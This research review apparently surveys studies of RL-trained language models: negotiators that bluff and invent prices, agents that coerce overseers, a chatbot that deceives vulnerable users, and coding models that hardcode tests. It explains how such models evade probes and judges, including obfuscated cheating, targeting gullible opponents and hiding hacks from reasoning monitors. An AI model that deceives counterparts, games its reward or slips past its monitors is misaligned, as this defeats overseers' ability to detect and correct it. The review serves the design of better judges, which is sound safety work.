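A larger model learned to bluff as well as to make low offers. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer on 802 products from Amazon, against a fixed copy of the same model that could not sell below cost. If the two sides made a deal, the buyer's reward was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. Paying the seller's cost earned 1 and paying the whole budget earned 0. A negotiation without a deal also earned 0, and offering more than the budget earned −1. The experimenters used no KL penalty.

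Training ran for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each, and the buyer's strategy went through four phases:

1. In the first 12 iterations, it stopped opening with offers close to its budget and learned to open much lower.
2. Until about iteration 20, it opened so low that sellers often refused, and the rate of completed deals fell to its lowest point.
3. Until about iteration 30, it opened slightly higher, and the deals returned.
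4. In the remaining iterations, it lowered its openings again but still closed about 90 per cent of deals, while its negotiations grew longer.

On 128 new products, the trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.77, up from 0.01 before training. GPT-5.4, the best model without this training, averaged 0.40. Both models made a deal about 92 per cent of the time, so the difference came from price. On completed deals, the trained buyer captured 84 per cent of the surplus, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.4.

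The experimenters attribute the last phase to increasingly sophisticated persuasion. The negotiations grew longer, which fits that explanation, but the experimenters didn't test the buyer without messages, so lower and more patient offers might account for much of the gain. In a sample dialogue, the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, it offered $50, then said $56 was its maximum and paid that. After training, it offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted, which gave the buyer a reward of about 0.79.

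The claim was false by $26, so it was deceptive, but it wasn't coercive because a seller who refused would have kept the cologne and been no worse off. A judge of threats should score this message as acceptable, so a developer who used only such a judge would leave the lie unpenalised. A measure such as belief misalignment could catch it, since the seller was left with a false belief about the buyer's limit.

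This kind of language can become common. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation, with a reward based only on the final agreement. In four of them, they counted messages with firm language, such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable", and messages with polite language. One of these four was CaSiNo, a game in which two campers divide food, water and firewood.

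| Negotiation | Firm, before training | Firm, after | Polite, before | Polite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | 1% | 11% | 16% | 59% |
| Craigslist sales | 3% | 23% | 53% | 51% |
| Job offers | 2% | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| Deal or No Deal | 2% | 2% | 8% | 36% |

The Craigslist figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 13.3 per cent for "final offer" and similar phrases. The models behind the Craigslist and job-offer figures were also trained to imitate example negotiations before reinforcement learning. CaSiNo therefore offers the clearest evidence that a payoff reward alone can produce firmer language, though Deal or No Deal shows that it doesn't always.

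The Craigslist buyer also appears to have learned a form of deception during the imitation stage, when the share of its messages that cited market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7 to 29.6 per cent. The scenarios contained no information about other prices, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer made up some of the prices it cited. A developer who wanted to avoid such claims would have to check the example negotiations as well as the reward.

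Firmness and politeness could each mislead a judge. A judge that relied mainly on hostile tone to detect threats would rarely flag these agents, even if one of them started making courteous threats. Treating "final offer" as a sign of a threat would penalise ordinary offers, and more often as training went on.

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that optimisation taught sellers to use psychological pressure and deception. In its examples, sellers say the price will go up unless the buyer commits within five rounds, or lie about demand and the condition of the goods. The method searches for a good sequence of emotions, such as anger followed by sadness, and adds the current emotion to the agent's prompt, leaving the language model unchanged.

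However, the experiment optimised only the buyers. The sellers received no emotional prompts and did not learn, so optimisation can't explain their tactics. Long and colleagues also give no counts showing whether such tactics became more common. Their examples suggest that ordinary models sometimes use pressure without being trained to, and reinforcement learning could strengthen this behaviour if it led to better deals. It is less clear whether it does. Buyers prompted to stay angry or disgusted often got lower prices than buyers with no emotional prompt, but negative emotions also made negotiations more likely to break down.

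### How often threats change decisions

None of these agents could carry out a coercive threat. They could make, accept or reject offers and walk away, so the worst they could do to the other side was refuse to trade. An agent could still have bluffed about some outside harm, and a gullible opponent might have given in. The published results don't measure this, so they are weak evidence that payoff training leaves agents free of coercion. Miceli-Barone and colleagues have released their trained models, so someone could count the threats in the models' messages with little effort.

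The agents that Smith and colleagues prompted to coerce did have tools for imposing penalties, so those tests are better evidence of whether coercion benefits the agent. In the three tests with an overseer, approval rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, but the effect varied widely. It was about zero when the overseer checked compliance with privacy rules, 8.6 points when the overseer reviewed a research report, and 13.9 points when the overseer reviewed computer code. Of the 47 combinations of models and tasks that Smith and colleagues could test, 14 showed a clear increase in approval and three showed a clear decrease.

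These averages include agents that refused to coerce anyone. Among agents that tried coercion, approval rose by about 15 points overall and by about 30 points in the reviews of code and research. Because the agents that tried may differ from those that refused, Smith and colleagues also estimated the effect of trying based on which agents had received the prompt, and found an increase of roughly 6 to 10 points. Some of this effect may have come from persistence, because coercing agents could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the overseer's first decision.

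It is also doubtful that the threats produced the approvals. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat in these three tests, and overseers approved 18 per cent of its requests. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98 per cent of its runs and had the same approval rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 made threats in every run and had lower approval rates, at 13 and 12 per cent. Nearly all of the 943 approvals that followed a threat came either at the overseer's first reply or after the agent had also argued its case.

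The overseers' reasons for rejecting requests also suggest that an agent trained against them would get little reward for making threats. Overseers usually named the coercion when they rejected a request after a threat, and in 77 per cent of these rejections they said that it had no bearing on their assessment. They held to this even when refusing put a named person at risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added in 13 per cent of its rejections that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. These figures cover only cases where the threat failed, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

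The overseers applied a written policy that made threats irrelevant to the right answer. A buyer, however, is supposed to care about what happens after a refusal, and giving in to the van seller's threat would save the buyer money. The scheduling test is closer to the buyer's situation because neither agent had authority over the other.

Coercion there improved the coercing agent's average result in nine of 18 pairings of models and worsened it in seven. The scoring explains these mixed results. An agent earned 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting. If a fair negotiator can expect an acceptable slot, an agent whose threats end either in its preferred slot or in no meeting must succeed more than half the time to do better. The coercing agents succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time, which was barely enough. Most of their failures came against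 Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the reward for coercion in training would depend heavily on which model the agent negotiates against.

Training could also teach agents to get more from threats than prompted agents do. Many scheduling negotiations collapsed because the coercing agent held out for more after the other side offered a compromise. The buyer of Amazon products had the same problem in its second phase and learned to concede enough to keep the deal. If the scheduling agents had learned to settle for an acceptable slot whenever a threat failed, they would have averaged about 0.76, roughly the same as deceptive agents, 69.7 per cent of whom got their preferred slot and only 13.4 per cent of whom ended without a meeting.

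A judge would then have to score threats much further above fair negotiation. With a penalty weight of 0.5, as in the van example, the judge could cancel the gain from the prompted agents' threats by scoring them just 0.07 higher than fair negotiation. If agents learned when to settle, it would have to score their threats about 0.5 higher, and a veiled threat that scored less than that would still produce a net gain.

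## Do models trained against a detector stop the behaviour or avoid detection?

Even if a judge removes the incentive to make open threats, an agent may still gain from veiled ones. Experiments on manipulation and on cheating in code give some idea of how often models find such gaps. Researchers trained a model on a task that rewarded misconduct and used a detector to discourage it. Cundy and Gleave ran a similar experiment with lies, but their reward directly favoured undetected lies. In the coding experiments, cheating is a way to do well at an ordinary task, as a threat would be for a negotiator.

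A model trained against a detector may stop misbehaving, learn to misbehave in ways the detector misses, carry on openly because the penalty is too small to matter, or become useless at the task. All four outcomes happened in the experiments.

### Judges as filters

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot with 8 billion parameters to please simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on the ratings over several rounds. They used four settings:

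- Users with a harmful habit, such as drug use, wanted encouragement.
- Users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see.
- Users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- Users with strong political opinions wanted agreement.

The chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations before training. Within a few rounds it was encouraging harmful habits and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

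The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these vulnerable users from a short background description given for each user. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice, even when the descriptions didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

A negotiator that learned to threaten only opponents that give in easily would be hard to detect from its average score. Suppose the van's seller threatened 2 per cent of buyers, and the judge scored those negotiations at 0.9 and all the others at 0.05. The average score would be 0.067, hardly more than the 0.05 of a seller that never made threats. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed most of the change in their chatbot. Tests for coercion should therefore include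 opponents that give in easily, with the results for them reported separately.

To prevent the harm, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before they entered the training data. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale with a low cut-off. In a fourth version, the chatbot trained on the vetoed conversations as examples of bad behaviour.

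These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking task, they stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began to steer users away from booking at all. The steering was harder to recognise as misconduct, and the filters let much of it through.

The filters failed differently in the conversations about harmful habits and politics. They removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline conversations that remained. A filter for threats could fail the same way if it removed only the clear cases.

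The evidence has some weaknesses. The users were simulated, and the researchers call one setting, about trying something harmful, unrealistic. The error bars cover variation between conversations, not between training runs, so the results don't show how often the filters would fail if the training were repeated. Mixing in standard safety data worked no better than the filters. Even at 75 per cent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

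### Penalties for cheating in code

A penalty gives a clearer signal than a filter, because the model loses reward for what the detector flags. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied penalties in a coding task where the model could hardcode the answers to tests. For example, if a test checks that a function turns 3 into 12, a program can pass by returning 12 without calculating anything. To detect signs of deception, they used a probe, a classifier of internal activations like the one Cundy and Gleave used.

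They sort the possible results into three types:

- **Honest.** The model doesn't cheat.
- **Obfuscated activations.** The model cheats and writes deceptive text, but its activations have changed and no longer trigger the probe.
- **Obfuscated policy.** The model cheats and writes text that the probe misreads as honest.

Training produced honest models when both the KL penalty and the penalty for detected deception were strong enough. This fits what Cundy and Gleave found about limiting drift. The combination probably works because the detection penalty removes the incentive for ordinary cheating and the KL penalty discourages the model from moving towards unusual text that the detector would misread.

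With a weak KL penalty, the result can depend on luck. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) adapted the same task and set the KL penalty's strength to 0.0001, where hacking and evasion were common in the earlier experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model against three detectors, with three runs for each. One detector was a probe. The other two estimated how early in its written reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because a hardcoded answer needs no working out. One checked the reasoning at five points and the other at one.

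| Detector | Runs that avoided near-total cheating | Cheating answers in those runs | Cheating answers in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0 of 3 | – | 95–97% |
| Early commitment, five points | 1 of 3 | 16% | 88–94% |
| Early commitment, one point | 2 of 3 | 9–13% | 93% |

A run without any detector ended with the model cheating in 98 per cent of its answers. Only three of the nine runs with a detector ended with much less cheating, and in those the model still cheated fairly often.

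A developer couldn't have told the better runs from the worse ones by the detector's score. In all six runs with the early-commitment detectors, the median score ended at zero, the best possible. With the single-point detector, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two. The policies in the bad runs had learned to keep the score down while still cheating. Zhou and Tao could see this only because they also ran the programs on hidden tests.

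The probe failed because the researchers had validated it on activations from the end of the program, but the training software read activations from a later position, where the score was almost zero from the first training step. The model therefore trained with practically no detector. Developers could catch this kind of error by running some known threats through the training software and checking that the judge still flags them.

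### Three tasks and ten runs each

Many more runs went into *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Its experimenters built three tasks in which a model with 4 billion parameters learned to cheat without any prompting:

- **Coding.** The model got 0.5 points for a program that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests. The loophole let it replace the tests with its own.
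- **Medical chat.** Each patient's question ended by suggesting a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model got 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for an incorrect answer that agreed with the patient.
- **Biographies.** The reward combined accuracy, detail and quality, but detail counted double, so the model could gain by making up facts.

Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds. A coding run counted as hacked if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the model almost entirely stopped producing correct answers. Without a detector, all ten runs on the standard coding problems ended in hacking.

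The first remedy tried in the coding task was to deduct 3 points whenever a probe or a language-model judge flagged an answer. Most runs still ended in hacking. Before training, the judge was 86 per cent accurate on labelled examples, but its accuracy fell as the model learned to make its cheating look legitimate. The trained model solved 12.7 per cent of new problems, barely more than before training.

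To see how much of this was due to evasion, the experimenters made artificial detectors whose errors followed no pattern that a model could learn to exploit. They randomly flipped some of the correct labels to give accuracies of 90, 70 and 50 per cent. The 90 and 70 per cent detectors matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both in preventing hacking and in preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

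The experimenters explain the success of the 90 per cent detector by comparing expected rewards. A cheating answer earns 3.5 points but loses 3 if caught, which happens nine times in ten, so it is worth 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average. At the stage when hacking usually rose sharply, an honest attempt had about a 35 per cent chance of being correct. It earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points, minus 0.3 because the detector wrongly flagged one honest attempt in ten, or about 1.25. Honest attempts were worth more, and with random errors this stayed true however long the model trained.

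The same arithmetic suggests that the real judge was too inaccurate from the start to make honesty the better choice. On the labelled examples, it caught only 67 per cent of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of other answers. At those rates, cheating was worth about 1.48 and honest attempts about 1.45. Even a small amount of evasion would increase cheating's advantage.

But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. With the 70 per cent detector, cheating was worth 1.4 and honest attempts only 0.65, so that detector should have done much worse than the judge. It did at least as well, which suggests that the judge became much less effective once the model learned the judge's weaknesses. The comparison would mean less if the model hacked in nearly all the runs with both detectors.

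Accuracy before training also predicted poorly which judge would be more robust during training. Qwen3 235B, the judge in the main experiments, and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, scored 85.7 and 85.2 per cent on the labelled examples. But a model trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of new problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for one trained against Qwen3 235B, and it hacked less. Letting the judge reason before giving a score made Qwen3 235B more robust but GLM 5.1 less robust.

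The experiment also tested whether a separate judge would detect what the training judge missed. In three of the runs that used Qwen3 235B as the training judge, its accuracy fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three judges that were not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same answers. Developers who train against one judge of threats and keep another for the final test can therefore expect the second judge, even one from a different company, to miss much of the same coercion.

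### How strong the penalty should be

The experimenters varied the size of the penalty, the detector's cut-off and how they applied its score. Penalties that took away a larger share of the reward early in training prevented hacking more effectively, with a correlation of −0.65 between that share and the rate of hacked runs. Small or rare penalties had no effect because cheating still increased the model's reward after the occasional deduction, so the model didn't need to evade the detector.

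Stronger penalties gave the model more reason to lower the detector's score by any available means, and runs with stronger probe penalties showed somewhat more evasion. The worst results came from doubling the usual weight of a graded penalty, which deducts points in proportion to the probe's score. In 40 per cent of those runs, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers that the probe scored as innocent. A graded penalty deducts points from nearly every answer, so if it is large enough, it can outweigh the reward for doing the task.

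A graded judge of threats can penalise ordinary haggling so heavily that the seller gains nothing from it. In the van example, with a penalty weight of 0.5, ordinary haggling loses 0.025 of its payoff of 0.5, which is well within the safe range. If the weight were 1 and the judge scored ordinary haggling at 0.5, haggling would earn nothing, and the seller would do just as well by saying nothing and making no sale.

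Discarding flagged answers, which the experimenters call screening, put less pressure on the model to evade detection. Screening with probes prevented the model's activations from changing to escape detection, but the model could still learn to cheat in text that the probe misclassified. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

Even screening with perfect labels failed in four out of ten runs. The labels marked an answer as a hack only if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. Screening therefore kept answers in which the model had tried to cheat and failed, or had replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Training on these answers taught the model to replace the tests. A filter for threats would miss cases in the same way if it removed only successful threats, or only those that improved the deal.

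In one run, a model learned to avoid a probe without ever hacking. The probe's cut-off was so low that it initially flagged about 60 per cent of answers, all wrongly, because the model wasn't hacking. By the end of training, it flagged almost nothing, and the model still wasn't hacking. But when the experimenters tested the probe on the trained model's activations for a set of known hacks, it caught only 48 per cent, down from 89 per cent before training. If the model had started hacking later, the probe would have missed much of it.

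A judge that reads only text can't lose accuracy in quite this way, because it gives the same message the same score whatever the agent has learned. But if an agent often loses points for ordinary offers, training would reward it for finding wording that the judge doesn't penalise, and it could later use similar wording for threats.

### Whether penalties change a model's activations

The two coding studies disagree about what a penalty teaches a model to do internally. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that a probe penalty encourages only text that the probe misreads. They also give a theoretical argument that the penalty should have only this effect under standard reinforcement learning. Roughly, the algorithm makes high-reward text more probable, but gets no information about which changes to the activations would lower the probe's score. They attribute the activation changes that did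 weaken their probe to reinforcement learning in general, because these happened with or without the penalty.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reaches the opposite conclusion, that an ordinary penalty on the reward is enough to teach a model to change its activations. The penalty used a probe on layer 22 of the model's 36 layers. The paper's best evidence is that activations shifted to lower the probe's score at that layer and to some extent at layer 18, while probes on layers 9, 27 and 35 showed no such shift. A general side effect of training would probably not be concentrated around the layer used for the penalty.

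That makes the penalty a likely cause in this experiment, though the two studies used different models, probes and coding tasks. The dispute matters less for a judge of threats that reads messages and offers, because both studies found that models learned to cheat in text that the detector misread. In the newer study, the model learned to do this first, and its activations changed only after cheating had become common.

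The studies' findings on how strong the penalty should be are easier to reconcile. The newer study kept the KL penalty at 0.001 throughout, so it didn't test the combination of strong KL and detector penalties that produced honest models for Taufeeque and colleagues. Its collapsed runs show that raising the detector penalty alone can backfire.

### Easier tasks and better detectors

Using easier problems also reduced hacking. The model could initially solve about 20 per cent of the standard coding problems and 49 per cent of an easier set. Without any detector, all runs on the standard set ended in hacking, compared with 60 per cent on the easier set, where hacking also rose sharply about 70 steps later on average. Doubling training to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems didn't merely delay the hacking.

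This may be because a cheating answer earned the same 3.5 points as a correct one, so cheating has hardly any advantage when most attempts at a problem are already correct. A developer could try something similar with negotiators by choosing practice scenarios in which honest haggling usually leads to a deal. The effect would probably be weaker, because a successful threat earns the van's seller more than honest haggling does.

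The experimenters combined their findings to improve their designs for the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the detectors' cut-offs to catch more hacks, replaced some of the hardest examples with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When using probes, they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them.

| Task and detector | Basic version | Change in hacking rate with the improved version |
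|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction in hacking | −23.2 points |
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |

The changes are relative to training without a detector. In medical chat, both improved versions reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in answer quality. The improved judge also eliminated hacking in the biographies. This is the best evidence so far that a language-model judge can work inside the training loop, since the basic version of the judge had achieved nothing there.

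However, with the improved judge, only about 32 per cent of the claims in the biographies were correct, up from 11 per cent without a detector but below the 49 per cent achieved by a model trained without the loophole. An answer counted as hacking only if it was very detailed and less than 20 per cent of its claims were correct, so a mostly inaccurate biography might not count. Similarly, a negotiator could stop doing anything that counts as a threat and still bargain less fairly than one that never had a reason to threaten.

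The improved probe in medical chat wrongly flagged about 48 per cent of innocent answers in a labelled test. The experimenters could tolerate this because they only discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. They also set some of the cut-offs using examples of the hacks they wanted to prevent, but developers may not have such examples for kinds of coercion they haven't thought of.

The improved probe helped little with the biographies, probably because training produced hacks unlike the ones the probe had learned from. It caught 68 per cent of hacks in labelled examples, but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared as hacking rose sharply. The experimenters acknowledge that nothing they tried fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, and that they tested only one small model.

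### Penalties on written reasoning

A developer might want the judge to read a negotiator's written reasoning for signs of an intended threat, but this can go wrong. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that played no part in building a released model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, unmentioned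 hacks became about four times as common.

In a similar run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that penalising the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking, though there was only one run of each kind. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

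A judge of threats should therefore score only messages, offers and actions. The developer could then read the reasoning as a separate check, but that check may not stay reliable. Zhou and Tao cite research in which penalties on a model's answers alone also made its reasoning less revealing, even on other tasks. Williams and colleagues' chatbot didn't write out its reasoning during training. When they later asked it to, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A negotiator might similarly describe a threat as helpful information about the consequences of refusing, and its reasoning might show no sign of insincerity.

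### From code and chat to bargaining

Most of the differences between cheating in code and coercion make the coding results look too pessimistic as a guide to coercion. A model can make a cheating program look legitimate without failing the tests, so it loses nothing by hiding the cheating. But a veiled threat may have less effect on the buyer than an open one.

The coding task also gave a stronger incentive to cheat than the van example gives to threaten. At the start, a cheating answer earned 3.5 points and an honest attempt about 1.1 on average. In the van example, a successful threat earns 0.8 and honest haggling 0.5. If a failed threat ends in no sale, threats earn more than haggling only if they succeed more than 62.5 per cent of the time, even without a judge. The coercing agents in Smith and colleagues' scheduling test succeeded less often than that. A penalty too weak to prevent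 cheating in code might therefore be strong enough to prevent threats.

The booking task is a closer match, because the chatbot's messages had to influence a user and also get past a judge. The chatbot found messages that did both, even though the judge was a more capable model than the one playing the user. But a threat only works if the other side understands it, whereas manipulation works best when the user doesn't notice it. A judge with the same information as the buyer should therefore recognise threats more easily than the filters recognised manipulation.

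Correct labels are harder to get for bargaining than for code or biographies. Hidden tests can show whether a program cheats, and a list of facts can show whether a biography is accurate, but people can disagree about what counts as a threat. The coding experiment made its artificial detectors by adding random errors to correct labels. A judge of threats trained on disputed labels would tend to miss the same threats as the people who wrote the labels.

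The experiments also provide little evidence about long negotiations. The coding tasks had a single answer, and the chatbot's conversations had one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attributed this to unstable training. A negotiator trained with better methods could learn to spread pressure over many messages, none of which looks like a threat.

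The result about vulnerable users is the most likely reason that bargaining would turn out worse than these comparisons suggest. Threats are a poor strategy on average if many opponents refuse to give in. An agent that learned to recognise those opponents could bargain honestly with them and threaten only the ones that usually give in. Its threats would then succeed much more often, so the judge's penalty would have to replace most of the deterrence that failed threats now provide.

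## How accurate and how robust the judge would have to be

Whether a judge can replace that deterrence depends on how often it flags threats, how often it flags ordinary bargaining by mistake, and how much reward the agent loses for each flag.

### The break-even condition

Suppose ordinary bargaining earns an average payoff of u, and threatening raises it by g. The judge flags threats at rate q and ordinary bargaining at rate f, and each flag subtracts λ. The average rewards are

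Ordinary bargaining: u − λf

Threatening: u + g − λq

Threatening therefore pays when

g > λ(q − f)

The condition also holds for a judge that gives graded scores, if q and f stand for its average scores.

Suppose g is 0.2. The van's seller would gain this much if its threats brought a price of $9,200 seven times in eight and lost the sale otherwise. With λ = 1 and f = 0.05, threatening is no longer worthwhile once the judge flags more than 25 per cent of threats, which is easy to achieve for open threats. But if the agent finds a form of threat that the judge flags only 10 per cent of the time, it loses just 0.05 more in penalties than it would by haggling, for a net gain of 0.15.

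A developer can remove this gain by raising λ above g/(q − f), but ordinary bargaining then loses λf on average. With g and f as before, the figures are:

| Share of threats flagged | λ needed to remove the gain | Average loss to ordinary bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.20 |
| 6% | 20 | 1.00 |

The loss to honest agents equals g/(q/f − 1), so for a given g it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A judge that flags 10 per cent of threats and 1 per cent of ordinary bargaining does honest agents the same harm as one that flags 50 per cent and 5 per cent. When threats are hard to recognise, reducing false positives can therefore help as much as catching more threats.

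With λ = 5, the form of threat flagged 10 per cent of the time is no longer worth using, but ordinary bargaining loses an average of 0.25 per negotiation to penalties, half of the 0.5 the seller earns by haggling its way to $8,000. The seller might do better to accept $7,200 at once, which would earn it 0.3 if the judge never flagged such a short exchange, compared with 0.25 for haggling after penalties. In a scenario where the best honest deal was worth less than 0.25 before penalties, it would do best to say nothing and make no sale.

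The formula also treats a rare, heavy penalty as equivalent to a frequent, light one, but the two may have different effects in training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the experimenters checked a random share of a model's answers against a gold standard and penalised the model when the proxy had overrated them. They varied the share and the size of the penalty but kept their product constant. When they checked 20 per cent of answers, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 71.4 per cent of the time. When they checked 2 per cent and made the penalties ten times as large, the figure was 67.2 per cent, hardly better than the 66.6 per cent without any checks. They think rare, large penalties work badly partly because a few penalised answers dominate each update.

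Checked answers also received the gold score instead of the proxy's, so frequent checks made the reward more accurate as well as deterring bad answers. This probably explains only part of the difference, since checking 5 per cent of answers without fines raised the figure only to 68.0 per cent. The models had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the experiment measured the general quality of answers rather than threats. Still, the result gives a developer a reason to make the judge catch more threats rather than increase the penalty for the few it catches.

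### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

The break-even condition has to hold for every form of threat the agent can discover, and an average detection rate can hide forms for which it fails. Suppose a developer tests a judge on 950 open threats and 50 hinted threats, and it flags 98 per cent of the open threats and 10 per cent of the hinted ones. Its overall detection rate is 93.6 per cent. With g = 0.2 and λ = 1, an open threat leaves the agent 0.73 worse off than haggling, but a hinted threat leaves it 0.15 better off. If the agent learns to make only hinted threats, the judge's overall detection rate falls to 10 per cent.

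Training changes what the policy writes, which statisticians call a shift in distribution. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model that predicts well on its original data may not produce good behaviour after this shift. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If only the third answer has the spurious feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. These rewards rank the two common answers correctly, but the rare answer gets the highest reward even though it is the worst.

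The result then depends on how hard the developer trains. Average quality starts at 0.74. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the best possible policy raises it to 0.82, mostly by replacing the second answer with the first. With a penalty of strength 0.02, the best possible policy gives the third answer 86 per cent of the time, and average quality falls to 0.47. The reward model and its accuracy on the original answers are the same in both cases.

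Equally accurate reward models can behave very differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models of each size for each task by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuning each one five times. For summaries of forum posts, the largest reward models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top score to different summaries out of 16 more than half the time. When the researchers trained a policy against one of the reward models, the models disagreed even more about the policy's summaries.

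Equally accurate reward models can produce policies with opposite faults. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compares two that were both 79.8 per cent accurate, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Neither could check facts, but the Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details and the Llama model to signs of diligence. When asked about studies, laws and companies that didn't exist, policies trained against the Qwen model made up details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. Policies trained against the Llama model left between 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Two equally accurate judges of threats might likewise produce one agent that hints at harm and another that hardly bargains.

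Accuracy still has some value. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted the results of training much better than accuracy on a general benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that accuracy may be misleading if the test answers are unlike those the policy currently writes. A developer should therefore test the judge on the agent's own negotiations, in the scenarios used for training, and repeat the test as the agent changes.

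A developer can also estimate the damage from a judge's errors before training. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the same formula as *CriticHack* for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β. If the developer samples many negotiations from the original model and gives each one a training reward R and a gold score G, the average gold score after ideal training is approximately

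sum of G·e^(R/β) ÷ sum of e^(R/β)

If G measures only coercion, the result predicts how coercive the trained agent would be. A developer could compare several judges this way without training against any of them. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate how much a reward would rise, though weak KL penalties required more.

By the same formula, a scoring error distorts the policy more when the penalty is weak. The van's hint received 0.4 more reward than correct scoring would have given it. With β = 0.1, the policy would favour the hint e⁴, or about 55, times as strongly as it should. Halving β squares that factor, to about 3,000. However, the estimate misses any threat that doesn't appear in the sample. Real training may also differ from the ideal, since the reinforcement-learning methods that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested gained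 considerably less reward than the theory allows.

### Using several judges

A developer could score each negotiation with several judges and use the highest coercion score, so the agent escapes the penalty only if all of them miss the threat. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested a similar idea for reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024). They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a larger model as the gold standard. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In some experiments they deliberately mislabelled 25 per cent of the training pairs, because human labellers often disagree that much.

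In best-of-n sampling, all three methods improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy labels. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented overoptimization in both cases, but taking the average didn't when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

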